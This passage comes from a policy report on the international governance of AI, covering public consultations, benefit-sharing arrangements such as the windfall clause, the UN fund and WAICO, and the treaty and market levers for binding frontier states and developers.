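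The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, repeated online surveys of roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round on what limits AI agents should observe when they act for someone. Developers don't control the survey questions, but they are also under no obligation to respond to the answers. The project joined the 2025 industry forum partly to bring its findings to companies that could use them.

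### Landemore's three-tier plan

In the Noema essay, Landemore proposes a quicker route than years of assemblies, starting with whatever can happen fastest and correcting it later:

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | Chatbots ask users worldwide what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it | A draft "constitution" within months, with regional differences shown |
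| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another, with AI as the facilitator | Human arguments that can correct the draft |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly | The power to approve, change or replace the earlier text |

The consultation would use chatbots that people already have. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels cites a working example of the online stage, Engaged California, a state government platform where residents discuss AI's effects on work. Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly so that the companies that started the process would not own it. The resulting constitution would not be legally binding, but governments and campaigners could cite it as they do the Universal Declaration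 of Human Rights.

Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and interviewing more of them would not solve this. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would have a margin of error of only a third of a percentage point if they came from a random sample, but that margin does not measure the error from leaving out people who never use chatbots, some because they object to them.

Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans, including people who did not use AI. Among those who used it at work every day, 54% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who never used it. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development to slow down or stop, but they were about as likely as everyone else to want government involvement (74% and 71%). A consultation of users might therefore measure public support for government involvement fairly well but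 give a badly wrong picture of how fast the public wants AI to develop.

Landemore replies that many constitutions now seen as legitimate began with worse exclusions, such as leaving out all women, and that later generations corrected them. But women often waited more than a century for that correction. The draft would also be the starting text for the later stages, and people tend to amend what is in front of them. It would be fairly cheap to interview a random sample of non-users by phone or in person at the same time, and to publish both sets of answers before drafting starts.

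### Can AI summarise opinions fairly?

Nobody could read a billion answers, so AI would have to summarise them. The most encouraging evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement with the best overall ranking, collects the members' criticisms and revises it.

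More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms. But the groups were small, and their members could read the result and object to it. In a worldwide consultation, hardly anyone could check whether the result still reflected their own opinion.

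Later work on larger collections of opinions is less reassuring. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues tested 18 language models on opinions from 3,000 people and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. This is a serious fault in a document meant to represent humanity, since the people most at risk from a technology may well be a minority.

The models also have their own leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and some models were more secular or individualist than any of those societies. The models also tended to reflect a narrower range of moral values than people around the world hold. It would be careless to assume that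 a model with such values can summarize other people's opinions without distorting them.

Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft summary, which would leave a record of their disagreements. This would help if the models had different faults, but a few developers train them on much the same text, so they may all miss the same thing. A better check would be to show the summary to randomly chosen participants from each region and ask whether it included what they said. Organisers could also publish participants' original answers, with names removed, so outsiders could write their own summaries.

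*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should have no part in formal democratic decisions, though they could help people find information and debate in public. By that standard, an AI-run consultation is acceptable as a way to start a debate, but much harder to defend if governments treat the draft it produces as a decision humanity has already made.

### Who sets the agenda

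Nearly all these exercises rank lowest on the authority scale, at "heard". Meta's promise to report what it did with the results comes close to "must be answered", but Meta chooses what to report and when. Collective Constitutional AI went further because the public's principles shaped the training of one research model, though Anthropic remained free to ignore them in its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as initial steps.

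The main criticism, made by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, is that developers choose the questions, often leave out the important ones and are not bound by the answers. Some exercises also exclude people who know little about AI. Chwalisz asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight, or is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

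Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody else could act on the results so quickly. Meta can change a chatbot's default manner without waiting for a treaty, and users in Nigeria benefit as soon as it does. This is a good reason for developers to consult people about how their products behave. But developers can decide just as quickly whether to train a more dangerous model or publish its weights, and Meta has not asked about either in any of its forums.

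Meta says a subject suits a forum if it is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects more than one product. Publishing a powerful model's weights meets all three conditions. Before its next release, the company could hold a deliberative poll on whether to publish the weights. The poll could have the same safeguards as an assembly, with independent organisers and a promise from Meta to reply.

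Even then, many people would doubt a process that a developer paid for. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. A regulator or a group of governments could commission the same poll from the same lab, and the developer could still act on the results immediately.

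## Tying membership to a share of the benefits

Benefit-linked membership would give a government useful benefits, such as computing power or money, in return for joining an arrangement on AI and following its rules. The rules might require a member to report its large data centres, keep untested models out of them, or stop selling chips to countries that have not joined. By contrast, a government that takes part in a consultation on AI gets a hearing and sometimes a reply.

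Frontier states have a practical reason to share the benefits of AI with countries that join a safety agreement. The agreement works badly if a developer can move to a country that never signed it, and a country with no frontier developers has little reason to pay for inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed sharing AI resources and technology as an incentive for such countries. Members may also get a vote, but several of the proposed arrangements do not include one.

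### Use, income and decisions

A country can share in a technology by using it, receiving some of the income from it, or helping to decide what happens to it. It can do any one of these without the other two.

In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers copy it for free. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Drivers everywhere could use it, but they received no income from Volvo and had no say over the company.

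A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for health programmes since 2006, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A patient in Malawi can benefit from the money without ever flying, but has no vote on the French tax that supplies much of it. Austria, by contrast, votes on the budget of the IAEA, the nuclear agency, even though its voters rejected nuclear power in 1978.

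Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to a say in how it is governed. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it weakens once people's basic needs are met. A claim to a say that rests on exposure to danger does not weaken in this way. Norway, for example, can pay for AI without help, but an attack by a rogue model could shut down a hospital in Oslo as easily as one in Lima.

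Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things a provider could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. All three are forms of use or income. Dennis and colleagues also want poorer countries represented in decisions about AI, but treat that as a separate step.

Access to an AI model can be worth a lot even without influence over the next one. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, so a government that won free access for its schools would have gained something valuable.

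### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The best-known precedent began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into an explicit bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI counterparts to both the agency and the treaty.

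The IAEA never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower described. The United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with each country directly, which let them choose the recipients and the conditions.

The agency gives its members useful but limited help. In the early 2020s its Technical Cooperation Fund aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year, and about 150 countries and territories received support. That target works out to about €600,000 each, enough for some training and equipment but far too little for a power station. In Senegal, the agency helped farmers near Dakar get rid of tsetse flies, which spread disease among cattle, by releasing sterilised males. Members' compulsory dues fund inspections, but this kind of help depends on voluntary contributions, which donors can reduce if they lose interest.

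The help gave recipients little influence. Members vote at the IAEA's annual conference whether or not they receive anything, and some also hold elected seats on its board. But a separate club of the main exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sets its own conditions for selling sensitive equipment, and most recipients don't belong to it. In 2008 the group let its members sell to India, which had never joined the treaty, so India got much of the benefit without making the promise that other countries had made.

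Suppliers could also stop providing the benefits. The United States provided Iran with a research reactor in 1967, then cut off its fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iran has since cited the cutoff as a reason for enriching its own uranium.

States without nuclear weapons did have one important power. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and a majority of members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They agreed to extend it forever in exchange for a stronger system of reviews, a promise to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests, and other commitments. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and members can no longer threaten to let the main treaty expire. A shorter extension might have preserved their bargaining power, but it would also have risked a treaty that protected them.

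Help meant for peaceful uses can also contribute to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada supplied. Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear help generally made weapons programmes more likely. Capable AI models pose the same problem, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with low-risk benefits, such as digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming.

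### Vaccines in exchange for virus samples

Most countries could not build a frontier model soon even if they tried, so their promise not to build one is worth less to the leading states than a promise not to build a nuclear weapon. Outsiders get better terms when they have something the other side needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes many benefit-sharing agreements as deals of this kind, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be seen as payment for genetic resources.

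In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Vaccine makers need samples to keep up with a changing virus, so Indonesia's refusal made a deal possible. After four years of negotiation, governments agreed on a system in which companies that use the WHO's flu network contribute money and promise supplies for a pandemic.

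The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to health needs.

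The World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted the agreement in May 2025. But it left the details of the exchange to an annex due by May 2026, and countries cannot ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO.

Poorer countries had a real part in negotiating these terms, whereas most get less of a say when a company offers them cheap access. They would still have no say over which vaccines companies develop. A promised share can also fail to arrive in an emergency. In spring 2021, when its own hospitals were overwhelmed, India held back most vaccine exports. COVAX, the international programme that relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, ran short of vaccines.

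### A large benefit or a safer one

Suppose a country can choose between two ten-year offers of computing power. A frontier state offers $100 million worth a year but can withdraw it at any time. A fund that the country helps to run offers only $60 million worth a year, or $600 million in total, but cannot stop supplying it without the consent of the recipient countries.

If the frontier state were certain to keep its word, its offer would be worth $1 billion. If there is instead a 10% chance before each year after the first that it withdraws for good, the expected total is 100 × (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1, or about $651 million, only slightly more than the fund would provide.

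If hospitals and tax offices had come to depend on the system, withdrawal might also force the country to spend $150 million replacing it. The third column of the table subtracts that cost, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Chance of withdrawal each year | Expected value of the larger offer | After the cost of replacement | Value of the fund's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $803 million | $747 million | $600 million |
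| 10% | $651 million | $559 million | $600 million |
| 15% | $535 million | $420 million | $600 million |
| 20% | $446 million | $316 million | $600 million |

The larger offer is better if the yearly risk is below about 9%. Nobody can measure that risk precisely, and a poor country might reasonably take more money now even if the risk is higher. The fund could also disappoint, since a country with one vote among many can be outvoted.

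The calculation leaves out what the frontier state might ask for in return. Suppose that after a year the country wants to support international inspections of AI laboratories, and the frontier state hints that this would end the arrangement. The country would risk losing $900 million in future benefits and facing a $150 million replacement bill. The threat alone could be enough to change its vote, in which case a benefit meant to reward the country for joining would have reduced its say.

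This danger is plausible. In 2026, many of the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Brookings reports that they were worried because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The signatories were America's partners, and the hold was apparently not aimed at them.

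Some precedents suggest ways to make a benefit harder to withdraw. Donors to Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi gets the money at once and investors are repaid as the donors pay. The IAEA has kept a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019, and members in good standing can buy from it if their supplier cuts them off.

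An AI arrangement could keep a reserve of computing power in several countries for members that lose access. Chips go out of date much faster than uranium, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. The reserve might also hold copies of model weights, though each copy would be another target for thieves.

### Who would control the benefits

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 article by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining the rules. The leading members would largely decide how much to share, and they could withdraw the benefits because they control the hardware. The article does not propose a voting rule for the countries that receive the benefits, so these countries might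 have no more influence than customers, though those that provide inspectors or close smuggling routes would have some bargaining power.

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways a provider could share benefits, including subsidising access, charging less in poorer countries and sharing profits. In each case, whoever pays would normally set the amount. They warn that frontier states could break their promises, and that conditions such as a requirement to use one company's cloud could stop a country from developing its own systems. They also report that in some models of competition between states, the race speeds up if sharing technology narrows the gap between leaders and followers. Sharing money carries less of this risk than sharing model weights, although a government could spend the money on chips.

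The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would share only income. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world economic output. It would sign early, while such profits still seemed unlikely and the promise cost little.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. Under its clause, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between that level and 1% of world output, and 20% on anything higher. It would owe about $171 billion in total, or about $21 per person if shared equally among 8.2 billion people.

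The company sets the formula when it signs, and a trust or other body would distribute the money. Recipients would not vote on the company's decisions. A contract should be harder to abandon than a mission statement, but with billions of dollars at stake, the company would have a strong incentive to look for a way out. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap due to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

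Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, proposes letting outsiders gain a share of the benefits by buying stock. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), one or more companies with shareholders from many countries would develop advanced AI. The companies would operate under government safety rules, and the shares would be protected against seizure by governments. Bostrom thinks that if such AI arrives soon, this would be more practical than creating a new international laboratory.

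Investors would choose how many shares to buy, and could vote for directors if those shares carried votes. This is the only one of these plans that could give outsiders both income and some say in decisions, but it gives most to those who are already rich. A 1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, close to Malawi's annual output. Even if Malawi could afford the stake, other shareholders would probably outvote it most of the time, and shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a particular product. The company's home government could also change the tax on foreign owners.

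An earlier plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposes a treaty under which member states would develop advanced AI together, share the results fairly and influence the direction of the work. That is a much better offer to outsiders than cheap subscriptions, but for the same reason it would require much more from the states that lead now.

### The UN's fund and its 27 centres

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to give the least prepared countries a basic level of skills, data, computing power and usable models. The United Nations report suggested starting with $1–3 billion, which could move a group of countries up one level of readiness in two to four years. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support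 developing nations* (2026).

All contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, they would need to process $6 trillion to raise $3 billion. Shared equally among the 92 countries the UN counts as vulnerable, that would come to about $33 million each. This could pay for a small national computing centre and people to run it, but not for training a frontier model.

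A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund. This would give recipients some influence over how the fund spends its money, but none over frontier developers. The UN report doesn't specify how the committee would vote, but it points to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion and has both donors and recipients on its board. When that board's members disagree, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes in each of two groups, one made up mainly of donors and the other of recipient countries and civil society. An AI fund could easily adopt the same rule early on, before its donors get used to deciding alone.

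The fund was still a proposal in late November 2026. The UN's network for building AI capacity had made more progress, with 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026). The centres are meant to help countries exchange expertise and find donated resources, such as training or computing time. This support helps countries use AI but gives them no formal vote.

The fund and the network offer help according to need and do not require countries to join a safety agreement, so neither is a full example of benefit-linked membership. This makes them less useful for enforcing rules, but also harder to use as a threat.

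### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closer to offering benefits in exchange for membership. Ten of the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 were African, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Iran, Togo, Vietnam and others joined on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

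By November the organization had 38 founding members and was still preparing to start work. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported.

Under the agreement, the body should keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair" for all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists widening access to AI, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software among the body's tasks. Aligning standards could matter a great deal because a shared standard determines whose products work together.

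The benefits are vaguer. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year for all developing countries, and Xi reportedly did not limit them to members. Participants in a July Brookings discussion thought the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. They also noted that China has so far helped other countries more through models anyone can download than through diplomacy. Countries can use those models without joining the organization.

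Public accounts of the agreement do not describe how the organization's council will vote. Equal votes would let the other 37 members outvote China on standards, but they might not feel free to do so because China would control much of the training and computing power. A consensus rule would let China block any decision, and votes in proportion to contributions would probably let it run the organization.

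At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". It is not yet clear how much say WAICO membership gives a government over Chinese developers, but it may help countries bargain. Kazakhstan, a founding member, has also joined Pax Silica. A country that belongs to both can ask each side to improve its offer, as long as neither insists on loyalty.

This table compares who controls the benefits in each arrangement.

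| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who can withdraw it | Whether recipients vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | Mainly the leading members | The states that control the chips | No voting rule set out |
| Options in Dennis and colleagues | Usually whoever pays | Usually whoever pays | Not part of the benefit |
| Windfall clause | The company, in a formula it signs | Nobody lawfully, unless the contract allows it | No |
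| Open Global Investment | Investors, by how much they buy | The home government, through taxes or seizure | Yes, if their shares carry votes |
| Proposed UN fund | Donors | Donors, by not giving again | Seats on a committee, with no voting rule yet |
| WAICO | Mainly China so far | Mainly China | Probably on the council, by a rule not made public |

### Do benefits buy off claims to a say?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing on its present course will probably strengthen the countries that already dominate AI. They say earlier efforts, such as those in genetic resources and space technology, rarely corrected imbalances of power. The word "sharing" can hide the dependence of poorer countries, which increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Governments that had been asking for a vote might stop asking if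 a frontier state offered them cheap models.

The usual reply is that poorer countries want access to AI more than a say over it. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments put help with skills and computing power first. It would be patronising to tell a health minister without a working data centre to refuse such help until the country gets a seat on a board. A ministry that can run its own tests is also much harder to mislead, and the United Nations report argues that basic capacity lets countries take part properly in talks on AI standards.

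But the consultation asked governments about their priorities, not whether they would give up a vote in exchange for computers. Free access to a model also doesn't address worries about what its successor might do. And a government may keep the benefit for itself. Training for a few hundred officials could help a ruling party more than the public, and an authoritarian government might use better AI to watch its critics.

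The charge seems right about benefits that a provider can withdraw at will, but much weaker when recipients help to control them. India may be able to insist on having some control. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and could use its size to demand both frontier access and the means to build its own systems. If India negotiated alongside smaller countries, they might get terms that none of them could get alone.

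Countries with less to offer can at least avoid the mistake of 1995 by making their promises expire when the benefits do. Suppose Kenya agreed to keep untested models out of its data centres for five years in return for five years of computing power. If the frontier states wanted the promise renewed, Kenya could ask for a vote on the testing rules as one of its conditions.

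## Getting powerful states and companies to accept decisions

A vote on testing rules would do Kenya little good if frontier developers could ignore the result. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to let other countries decide what its developers may do. Outsiders could seek that agreement in a treaty, pressure the two governments, or persuade developers to agree to be bound by such votes.

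### How a state can refuse

Apart from the Security Council, almost no international body can impose a rule on a state that never accepted its authority. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state can stay out of a treaty. If it joins, it can usually refuse a later amendment and remain under the old text. It can also leave in whatever way the treaty allows, usually after giving notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

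An American president's agreement may not be enough either, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

Powerful states have also ignored rulings that did legally bind them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop supporting rebels in Nicaragua and pay for the damage, and the United States refused. In 2016 a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China called the ruling null and void.

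### A vote that binds the losers

A state can agree in advance to accept decisions it votes against. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, have done this for changes called adjustments, such as an earlier end date for a chemical the treaty already covers. The procedure has five steps:

1. A government proposes an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat sends it to all members at least six months before they meet.
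2. Members consider it in the light of the expert panels' reports.
3. They try to reach consensus.
4. If every effort fails, they vote under the treaty's double majority: two-thirds of all votes cast, with a majority in both the developing and the developed group.
5. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted no, normally six months after the UN circulates it. Nobody has to ratify it.

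Members have never needed the fourth step, because they adopted every adjustment by consensus, at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The rule may still have helped, because a government that could lose a vote has a reason to compromise. But nobody knows whether the United States would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

In 2006, an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were commitments between governments and not law that American judges would enforce. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a law for an international vote to bind an American company.

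The power to adjust is also narrow. When members wanted to limit a new group of gases in 2016, they needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could divide its rules the same way. Members might vote to lower a limit on the computing power used in training, but need an amendment to ban a new training method.

Governments accepted the ozone vote partly because members could not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that left would have lost both customers and suppliers.

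### A rule that lets objectors out

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. When the organisation's assembly adopts a change to them, the change binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline.

The assembly adopted amendments by consensus in June 2024, including one that created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The organisation formally notified governments that September, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to object. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July. Although it was already leaving the organisation, the amendments would have bound it if it had not rejected them. American officials said that the new text would let the organisation order lockdowns, although the regulations leave such decisions to governments. The amendments took effect for most other countries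 on 19 September.

| | Ozone adjustment | Health Regulations amendment | Ordinary treaty amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state says nothing | It is bound | It is bound | It is not bound |
| A state objects | It is still bound | It escapes if it objects in time | It escapes |
| American experience | No adjustment has gone to a vote | Rejected the 2024 changes | Ratified the 2016 ozone amendment in 2022 |

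An opt-out rule works well for governments that don't object to a change but might take ten years to get it through parliament. It doesn't stop a determined objector from opting out. An AI body with this rule could quickly sign up most of the world, but the United States and China could both still opt out.

### What the United States and China say about binding rules

The United States opposes them. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that it would press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies, ahead of their summit in Miami in December. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. He repeated the point at a summit in China in November, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human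 control of military SI* reported. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, which the administration prefers to "AI".)

The government has not imposed such binding rules at home either. According to Brookings, a June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

China is more supportive of a UN role. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called for a global framework built on "broad-based consensus", with the UN as the main channel. It is unclear from this whether China would obey a decision it opposed. If "consensus" means that nobody objects, China could block any rule it disliked. The spokesman also welcomed direct talks with the United States, according to Global Times' *China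 always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

Those talks have moved faster than anything at the UN. In September the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. VOA also reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions, but neither government put it in a written statement.

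### Access to markets

States without frontier developers of their own can still refuse to buy from foreign ones. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX.

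The Paris Call is a voluntary declaration that France launched on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the first signatories, including the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and executives of ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

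The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

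Macron's condition would supply a penalty, but it requires only a signature, and a company could sign and then do nothing. It would be better to require the test results. Shipping offers a precedent. Countries in the main treaty on pollution from ships apply its rules to every foreign ship that enters their ports, even if the ship's own country never joined.

France could not do this alone, because the EU sets most of the rules for selling AI in its members' markets. ABC Color's account of the November meeting mentions officials from the UN and the OECD but none from the EU. The European Commission has suitable powers under the EU's AI Act, which lets it restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

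Whether a developer will comply to keep access to a market depends on what the buyer demands. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the EU. If the EU requires outside tests that cost $1 billion a year, the developer will probably accept them to stay in the market. If the EU demands that it stop training a stronger model anywhere, and complying would lose it $15 billion a year in sales to rivals, the developer would do better to leave Europe and give up the $10 billion. Market access therefore seems fairly strong for getting tests and disclosure but weak for stopping research. It is weaker still against models that anyone can download.

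The seller's government can also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A year later the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took the models offline, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Macron replied that nobody would buy American AI if someone could switch it off at any moment, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. The G7 countries then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. Cutting off customers hurts American companies, but a country whose hospitals rely on a model would be harmed sooner.

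### Chips, minerals and energy

Suppliers of chipmaking equipment have the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which need its parts and engineers for years after the sale. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory in AI chips. If the Dutch or South Korean government restricted these supplies, developers everywhere would eventually have fewer new chips.

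But these governments have mostly used such powers to help the United States. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging. Acting against the United States would be harder, because it makes some of the machines' essential parts and helps to defend the Netherlands. Supply controls also weaken with use. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korean companies began looking for other suppliers and making more of the materials themselves.

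Restricting mineral supplies can influence the United States, but the best example is China's. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. At the September 2026 summit, the American side was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but nearly all of it is used in products other than AI chips, especially batteries.

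Energy is the weakest of the three, because the United States and China can produce most of their own electricity. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the power it sold to three American states, and suspended it a day later when Trump threatened higher tariffs on Canadian metals. Countries with cheap power could still set conditions for hosting data centres. But Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, these countries will have little left to bargain with.

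### Acting together

A single country that makes a threat is easy to punish, so most of these measures need several countries to act together. In September, about 20 governments, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain capabilities. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted firmer action and called on every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

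None of the 20 governments promised that. Several important suppliers and customers have also moved closer to the United States. Brookings reports that Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June. They could still demand tests from American developers, but they would now risk more by doing so.

Some campaigners would apply the same pressure without giving most countries a say. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home and use their control over chips to stop its development elsewhere. That could restrain China, but only if the United States wants the ban.

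Others want mid-sized economies to build more for themselves. *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) promotes a plan for them to develop frontier models together. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that eight European companies, including ASML and the French developer Mistral, promised joint projects in December 2026, some of which would expand Europe's computing capacity. A country with a good alternative can more easily refuse an American model, though such projects will take years.

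| Lever | Who could use it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU, India, Japan and other large buyers | Fairly strong for tests and disclosure, weak for stopping research |
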